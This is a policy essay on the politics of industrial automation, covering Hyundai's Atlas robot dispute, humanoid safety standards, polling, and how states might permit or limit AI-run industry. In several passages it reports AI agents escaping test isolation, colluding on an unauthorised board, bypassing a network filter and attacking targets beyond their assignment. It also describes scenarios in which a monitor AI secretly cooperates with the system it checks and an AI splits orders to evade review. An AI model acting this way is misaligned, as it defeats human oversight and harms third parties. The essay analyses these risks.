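Ports continue to automate some of their work. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the contract was public, describes yard cranes in New Jersey that move partly by themselves, so one worker can handle several by video. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. According to Fortune (2025), employers argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore.

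Under the West Coast dockworkers' contract, by contrast, the union accepts that robotic terminals displace workers, and it may not interfere with labour-saving devices, as the employers' association PMA presents the terms. One terminal in Long Beach already uses driverless trucks and cranes. At the East and Gulf Coast ports under contract, full automation could not begin until the last three months of 2030, even if every machine were ready.

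### Hyundai and the Atlas robots

On 5 January 2026 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor presented the commercial version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai planned to use the robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and then in other factories. Within weeks its Korean union said that no robot would enter a factory without a labour agreement.

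The union, worried about costs, estimated that staffing one position around the clock takes three workers and costs 300 million won a year, or about $208,000, according to the Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall*. Industry estimates put the price of an Atlas robot at 200 million won, plus 14 million won a year for maintenance. The robot would pay for itself in about eight months if it replaced all three workers, or in more than two years if it replaced only one. Experts told the newspaper that Atlas would need at least four to five years to become useful in factories, and that replacing skilled workers on a large scale could take decades.

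In June, more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to allow a strike (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). They wanted guarantees of employment and working conditions related to AI, as well as a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. They struck for 60 hours in all, including the first full-day walkout in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026).

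At the end of August, 61.5% of those voting accepted a deal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* lists a monthly pay rise of 100,000 won, bonuses, 15 company shares for each worker and 500 new technical jobs. The union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member, or about 1.6 trillion won in total, roughly half of what the 30% bonus alone would have cost.

The union got much less on robots than it had asked for. Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology and to respond jointly with its employees to changes in the industry, according to Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) adds that the two sides will discuss employment again when the company introduces new businesses. No report of the deal mentions a right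 to refuse robots or a ban on layoffs. La Gaceta's *Parar los motores, negociar la IA* (2026) points out that informing workers, consulting them and needing their consent are very different obligations.

The dockworkers had a stronger position than Hyundai's Korean workers because ships bound for New York can't easily unload in a country without the union. Hyundai can test Atlas robots in Georgia, where it faces no union resistance, and bring them to Korea once they work. Its Korean workers also opposed "smart factory" technology in 2014, but Hyundai now uses it throughout its operations. This suggests the union can slow the introduction of Atlas and make it more expensive, but probably can't keep the robots out permanently.

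Other carmakers have met less resistance. *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (Chea, 2026) reports that the head of the International Federation of Robotics says German unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. But she represents the robot industry, and one of the article's examples of European tolerance is a non-union BMW plant in South Carolina. No carmaker has yet asked a strong union to accept humanoids in large numbers.

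### Safety rules for robots that can fall over

Most workers can't judge whether a robot is safe. They rely on technical standards, which manufacturers, employers, regulators and sometimes unions negotiate, so the standards act as a form of consent on the workers' behalf. ISO, the international standards body, revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. A robot may work near people without a fence if, for example, it slows and stops as they approach or limits the force of any contact to what the human body can tolerate.

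These methods work well for an arm bolted to the floor, which is usually safe once it stops. A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. If an 80 kg humanoid's centre of gravity drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases as much energy as a 32 kg sack dropped from two metres. The robot could crouch before switching off, but that takes time, and the fault may be in the system that keeps it balanced.

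By 2025, experts from robot makers, including Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, were drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. They have to settle questions that older standards did not need to cover, such as how far away people must stay, how a robot should stop on stairs or while carrying a load, and how a maker can prove that a fall is unlikely enough. Proving this is especially difficult if a learned model controls the robot's movements, because nobody can test every situation the robot might encounter. Agility has avoided much of the problem by running its humanoid, Digit, in areas closed to people.

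The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machines and requires makers to protect safety systems against hacking. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must check safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A company could therefore save time by letting AI choose a robot's tasks while a simpler, fixed system handles emergency stops. Following an officially recognised standard makes it easier to show that a machine complies. Without one for balancing robots, each maker has to assemble its own evidence of compliance.

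The United States has no federal standard specifically for industrial robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and inspectors often look to industry standards to decide what that duty requires. An American factory could therefore introduce humanoids sooner, but its owner would be less sure what a court or an inspector would accept after an accident.

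American workers injured on the job usually get compensation without having to prove fault. In return, they generally can't sue their employer, but they can sue the robot's maker. In the EU, new liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the injured person would struggle to prove one. These rules should make people more willing to work beside robots, but they also give makers a reason to wait to sell robots until they have good evidence of safety.

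Safety rules would delay robots most in older plants and in repair work, where people will be working near them for years. The rules would matter much less in a new factory with nobody on the floor, so strict ones could encourage companies to remove the last few workers.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys show widespread unease about AI, but pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general rather than robots in factories. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half were more concerned, 10% were more excited, and most of the rest felt both equally. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

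AI experts are less likely than the public to expect job losses. In Pew surveys published in April 2025, 64% of 5,410 American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of 1,013 AI experts. The experts know the technology better, but many also work in the industry that would benefit.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Slower development was the only drawback of keeping the rules that the question mentioned. The majority would probably have been smaller if the question had also mentioned giving up higher income or letting China move ahead.

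Europeans seem more comfortable with robots at work. In a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 EU residents, published in 2025, more than 60% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, though 84% thought they needed careful management. The interviews took place in spring 2024, before humanoids had reached many factories. In the United States, opposition to data centres appears to be close to 70%, according to Gradient Flow, which doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the question.

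General concern doesn't reliably predict what people will refuse. Hyundai's workers voted overwhelmingly for a strike over robots and pay, but two months later most of those voting accepted a deal that gave them money and very little control over the robots. Concern matters more when it is tied to a particular plant, employer or election.

### Ways to share the gains

Profit shares are the most direct way to win over workers who could otherwise stop production. In 1960 West Coast port employers agreed to pay $5 million a year towards pensions and guaranteed wages in return for freedom to mechanise. The American car workers' union also wants a share of the gains from AI robots, according to the headline of Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026). Profit shares give workers a reason to help automation succeed, but profits can fall just when workers most need the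 money. Hyundai's net profit dropped by more than 20% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* (2026). Profit shares also exclude people whom an automated company never hires.

Public ownership would also provide income to people without jobs. The government of Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend, and a country could similarly buy shares in robot makers, mines and power companies. Payments could then grow with the automated economy. The main weakness is that politicians control the fund. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. A government that owned the machines would also depend even less on its taxpayers.

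Supporters of a robot tax point out that many countries tax wages more heavily than machinery, which can make automation profitable even when it barely raises output. A tax could correct this and pay for retraining. Critics reply that it would discourage useful investment, and that nobody can say exactly what distinguishes a robot from an ordinary machine.

How much a robot tax slowed adoption would depend on how good the robots were. For the $30,000 robot in the earlier payback calculations, a tax of $10,000 a year would lengthen the payback time only from about five months to six if the robot saved its owner $69,000 a year, but from 22 months to five years if it saved $16,000. A tax could therefore considerably delay the adoption of mediocre robots, but it would hardly slow the adoption of excellent ones and would raise a lot of money from them.

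Job guarantees come closest to what Hyundai's union demanded. A company can promise not to dismiss anyone because of automation and let its workforce shrink as people retire. This costs fairly little if robots arrive slowly, but far more if they can do most jobs within a few years. It also protects only current employees, not young people looking for work. The state could instead offer work to everyone. In 2020 an Austrian town began to guarantee a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least a year, and researchers found that participants became better off and happier. But the scheme helped only about a hundred people, and a government that had to create millions of jobs might struggle to make them worthwhile.

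### When the state no longer needs its citizens

These arrangements last only as long as somebody can enforce them. Binder warns that full automation would weaken citizens' influence over their governments, which have always needed them to pay taxes and fight. He compares citizens to horses, which lost their role in farming and war once engines could replace them. He also writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", since rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people.

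Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Pensioners also have great political influence in many democracies, even though few of them work or serve in the army. Established courts, parties and elections can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need.

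These examples weaken Binder's warning but don't refute it. Even the richest oil state has needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to retire one day. No country has tested whether elections would protect citizens if machines did all the work and all the policing. Share ownership might not protect them either, because a government that didn't fear its citizens could confiscate their shares.

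Binder doesn't consider this outcome inevitable, and workers would lose their leverage late. During the early hiring boom, a strike would cost companies more than it does today. Labor Notes says that port employers want automation partly to weaken such strikes, and the dockworkers will negotiate their next contract in 2030. Workers and voters who want a lasting share of the gains therefore have good reason to settle the terms while factories still need workers.

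## What states would have to allow

Only national governments can grant some of the permissions that automated industry needs. They decide whether a power grid must have human operators, which machines companies may export, and how much of a country's capital to direct into factories. Binder doubts that governments could keep refusing these permissions, because each would fear a rival that granted them. By late 2026, governments had new reasons to doubt that AI would stay within its instructions.

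### Letting AI run plants and grids

Machines already make some industrial decisions without human approval. When a relay detects a short circuit, it disconnects the power line in a fraction of a second, before an operator could approve the action. But engineers decide in advance what the relay may do. An AI running a grid would also choose which power stations to start and, in a shortage, which customers to cut off.

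American rules require certified human operators in grid control rooms and a licensed operator at the controls of any running conventional nuclear reactor. Regulators would have to change these rules before AI could run the power system alone. Under the European Union's AI Act, people must be able to oversee and stop AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply, though they needn't approve every action. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Automated purchasing would need fewer legal changes, because a model law adopted by almost every American state lets two computer programs make a binding contract even if no person has reviewed it.

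Control would probably pass to AI gradually. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which most people at first refuse to let AI buy things unsupervised, then start to allow small purchases as the systems prove reliable. The labour needed to check decisions would also encourage companies to hand over control. If a plant's AI made 10,000 decisions a day and a person took a minute to approve each, approvals would occupy about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. After five doublings of output, industry would need 32 times as many approvers. A company could ask people to approve only the largest orders, but an AI could avoid scrutiny by splitting a large order into small ones.

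A second AI could check the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that a monitor that uses a tenth as much computing power per step as the main system could check a tenth of its steps for 1% of the main system's computing power. In the darker ending of their scenario, monitoring fails because the older monitors can't understand the newest AI and a more capable monitor secretly cooperates with it. Officials in the scenario still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept the AI's advice. Even when an AI isn't scheming, an official who can't follow its reasoning but has seen it be right a thousand times will usually approve what it recommends.

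### Trust in late 2026

AI companies learned in 2026 that the barriers around their systems could fail. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

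OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Both companies still released new flagship models in November.

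Most of these agents were being tested on hacking, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI would run a cement works, but the safety of an automated plant would depend on similar barriers. Waiting for better models may not solve the problem, because a government could get an AI that is capable enough to run a grid but still exceeds its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off, and in 29.2% of runs it attacked targets outside its assignment without anyone asking it to. The figure for an older OpenAI model was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

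Political responses were weaker than the companies' own pauses. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that days earlier the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, and that the next exchange was due by November.

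Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. METR's stay at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get close access, but it doesn't show that they can publish everything they find.

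These measures apply to the companies that develop AI. A utility could give a model control of its grid without breaching the accord, and an auditor who approved the developer's controls would not have inspected the utility's. Governments that wanted to permit this would still need a separate way to test it, perhaps starting with plants that can shut down safely.

### Special zones and wartime investment

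A government that wanted to build quickly could set up special economic zones, where rules are lighter than in the rest of the country. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both do this in 2028 to speed up a military build-up. Officials waive red tape, AI acts as central planner, and investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move in for very high pay and take instructions from the AI. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligence manages the work. That rate, 12 million robots a year, exceeds the 5–10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible without superintelligence even two years later.

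According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo could imagine a 2030 in which AI stayed under control and most people's lives were much the same, but with zones full of robot factories nearby.

Lighter rules would save some projects much more time than others. A zone with every permit already in place might have saved Micron's New York project up to 39 months, but would have saved Terafab only about four. It would not make gearboxes, turbines or EUV machines arrive any sooner. A zone could also help with oversight, because a government could let AI run everything inside it under close inspection while still requiring human approval for the national grid outside.

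Governments could also direct capital, as they did in the Second World War, when the US government paid for many new plants and let private firms run them. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that superintelligence could convert an economy about five times faster than governments did then. In their fictional scenario, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first, to seize data centres from weaker AI companies. This would raise the leading company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. They concede that the seizures would be a political and legal nightmare if the owners resisted.

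In Binder's model, if new plants take six months to start operating, raising investment from 30% to 50% of output brings the first doubling of electricity forward by a year. That could let a country meet a 2030 deadline it would otherwise miss, but only if it had already automated the work.

### The competition argument

Binder argues that governments could not hold out because "someone would say yes." He expects that an economy that doubled every year would be enormously profitable and would supply more of every kind of weapon. If the United States refused to build one and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. The temptation would remain, because any country that gave in would be vastly richer within a few years.

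The fourfold advantage he expects from a two-year lead depends on output doubling every year. In general, a lead of L years multiplies output by 2 to the power L/d, where d is the doubling time in years. The table assumes that the two countries have equal output at first and that the follower's output does not rise until it starts.

| How often output doubles | Leader's advantage after two years |
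|---|---|
| Every year | 4 times |
| Every 20 months, with half of output reinvested | 2.3 times |
| Every 3 years | 1.6 times |
| Every 4.5 years, as in Binder's first doubling | 1.4 times |

The bottom row is the most relevant before 2031, because any industrial explosion would still be in its slow first phase. China's manufacturers already produce nearly twice as much as America's, so a lead that multiplied America's output relative to China's by 1.4 would not close the gap. The competition argument is therefore much stronger for the 2030s than for the next four years, although governments that expect fast growth later might start early.

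The leader's advantage would stop growing once the follower reached the same rate, unless growth itself accelerated. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers accelerating growth of the form

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the speed. Larger economies then grow faster. Suppose two countries start at 100 and 50, and k is 0.005. After one year they produce 200 and 67, and after 18 months 400 and 80, so a twofold lead has become fivefold.

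Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. Davidson thinks AI might raise the American share to about 70% if it had an effect like the one the Industrial Revolution had on Britain's share. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. They could cut off trade with everyone else, though he imagines that a sudden break might temporarily reduce all countries' output to a third of its previous level.

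Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart, and AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. If German workers used American AI to learn to build robots in German factories, the new industry would grow in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that spies and imitators work at human speed, too slowly to keep up with a country progressing 100 times faster than normal. At one doubling a year, however, a rival that copied a new robot within 18 months would remain a serious competitor.

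### Who could go ahead alone

Few countries could get the machines for an automated economy by 2030, though many have enough raw materials. Binder writes that such an economy "could be built almost anywhere", but EUV machines come only from the Netherlands, with German parts. Companies based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make nearly all the most advanced processors and memory. China makes nearly all humanoid robots and about 90% of the rare-earth magnets that strong, compact motors need.

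Each of these countries can therefore hurt the others. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export some magnets, and Musk said the same month that the rule had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robots. Governments can also restrict AI itself. Binder notes that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States temporarily put export controls on it.

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, which provides a partial test of such controls. The controls have forced Chinese chipmakers to use slower methods but have not stopped them. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast in 2025 that China's stock of AI computing power would double in the year to mid-2026, with Huawei's chips providing just over half of the increase, smuggled chips 30% and legal imports the rest.

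The countries that supply EUV lithography could probably keep others behind in advanced AI for years. They have much less control over robots, whose motors and sensors use simpler chips. Export controls also don't restrain the countries that impose them, which are among the best placed to start an industrial explosion. If the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries all refused to allow one, their refusal could well hold beyond 2030 because nobody else could quickly replace what they supply, but it would be difficult to get all of them to refuse.

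### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, such states might grow faster because they can make people consume less and reinvest more, and because they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

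Reinvestment probably matters more, because its effects compound. China invests about 40% of its national income, roughly twice the American share. In the simple model used earlier to compare consumption, an economy that invests 40% grows 32% a year, and one that invests 20% grows 16%. If the two started at the same size, the first would be nearly twice as large after five years. But Binder expects owners everywhere to invest much more in an automated economy, which would narrow the gap.

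Politics could widen the gap again. Hiebert, in *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, expects public anxiety about robots to be hardest to manage in open societies. The UnPopulist's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* argues against the theory that a strong executive can override the interest groups and popular pressures that block coherent policy. But industrialisation, measured by rail freight, energy use and steel production, seems to be one of the few areas where autocracies may have outperformed democracies.

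Cambridge Blog's *Authoritarianism a force unchained* (2022) answers that authoritarian regimes can start growth but are poor at sustaining it, partly because they create tensions that can bring them down. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) notes that the first industrial nations were liberal and argues that property rights and freedom of contract made their growth possible. These are good reasons to doubt that autocracies would win over several decades, but they are weaker for a contest that ends in 2030, when starting quickly would matter more than sustaining growth.

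AI might also make central planning work better. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that an AI could take over the calculations that markets perform, but would struggle to learn what people want and how much they would pay for it. That weakness would be serious in making consumer goods, but would matter less in an economy that mostly built steelworks and power stations, whose needs engineers can measure.

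China's published robot plans are much more cautious than the zones in *AI 2027*. In January 2023, seventeen government departments set a goal of doubling the number of robots per manufacturing worker between 2020 and 2025. The industry ministry's October 2023 guidance on humanoid robots called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027, and listed dangerous work, manufacturing and services as the main uses. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. None of these targets requires industry to run without workers.

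The Chinese government has also tried to restrain the boom. In November 2025 its planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, and that near-identical products could flood the market and leave less room for research. State support can quickly create a lot of manufacturing capacity, but it doesn't guarantee that the robots will do useful work.

### Arguments for speed and for slowing down

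The argument for speed is partly military. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian states could use it for conquest. It also claims that every month of lead makes the world safer, because a country in a very close race would risk losing if it took time to be careful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows how AI companies have promoted the race through advertisements and white papers. The companies' interest in lighter rules doesn't make the argument wrong, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. In *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause treaty, but the leading American company questions why it should stop while it is winning.

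Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would slow America too little to decide the race. This is plausible for tests and audits of software, but limits on factories would slow a country far more. In an economy that doubled every year, a one-year delay would leave a country with half the output it could have had.

Slowing down would give people more time to find out whether they can control AI before it controls much of the physical world. Forethought points out that many routes to an AI takeover require physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. Kokotajlo expects competition between the United States and China to override normal caution, according to Rodriguez, and calls for urgent international coordination. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,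 a 2025 collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. If ambiguity is the larger danger, even talks without binding limits could help, because a government that can't tell how far ahead a rival is may speed up just in case.

Sceptics of superintelligence and believers in it might agree now on conditions for slowing down later, without first settling who is right. In the Astral Codex Ten comments on Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a negotiated slowdown, one sceptic promised to support some international agreements under conditions that included AI raising economic growth above 10% a year and job losses pushing unemployment above 20%. But machinery output could double several times before it raised national income by 10%, so a limit on industry would need an earlier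 trigger, such as sales of robots or machine tools.

### What a limit would have to count

An enforceable limit has to cover things inspectors can find. New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and up to 18 inspections a year. Factories already use millions of industrial robots, so inspectors would have to focus on scarcer or more visible things.

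| What to count | What makes it easier to find | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | They are large and use a lot of power | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| EUV machines | One company makes and services them | Use older machines or develop its own |
| Precision gearboxes | Few companies make them in large numbers | Divert them from other machinery |
| New robots | Makers keep production and sales records | Convert car plants, or improve simple robots with new software |
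| Factories and power stations | Satellites can see construction | Claim that people will run them |

No single count would be enough, because a country could stay within a limit on robots and still build thousands of self-driving excavators and fixed arms. Comparing the counts would help, because a region that used far more steel and electricity than its declared factories needed would attract attention.

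Inspectors would have years to catch a small violation but much less time to catch a large one. Suppose one country kept its industry at a constant size while another secretly built an automated sector that started at a hundredth of that size and doubled every year. The secret sector would catch up in 6.6 years, or in 3.3 years if it started at a tenth of the size. By the time it caught up, it would be very hard to hide, but it might also be too large to shut down without a war.

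A rule that people must approve important decisions would be the hardest to verify. Inspectors could count the staff in a control room and read the logs, but they couldn't easily tell whether the operators understood what they were approving. To test this, inspectors could run surprise exercises in which the AI recommended something plainly wrong, and see how often the operators refused.

Enforcement could also become oppressive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) warns that AI able to replace most human labour could eventually become cheap to train, so a ban might require increasingly strict surveillance. If the cost halved every year, a project that cost a billion dollars today would cost about a million in ten years and be far easier to hide. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten worry about who would set the permitted pace, and whether officials would use that power to create shortages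 and enrich themselves. One commenter imagines immigration agents being sent to find illegal data centres. A limit on factories would intrude less on private life, because plants such as steelworks are too large to hide in homes.

AI might make inspection less intrusive. An April 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* discusses automated arms inspection, which could verify compliance without revealing confidential information. For example, software might read all a factory's records and report only how many robots the factory had made. *AI 2027* describes a more ambitious method, in which two countries design an AI that obeys their treaty and gradually replace their own systems with it. A country that backed out when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already enforced the treaty. Both methods depend on AI that neither side can secretly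 alter and that reliably does what the treaty requires. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the new AI serves the systems that designed it rather than the treaty.
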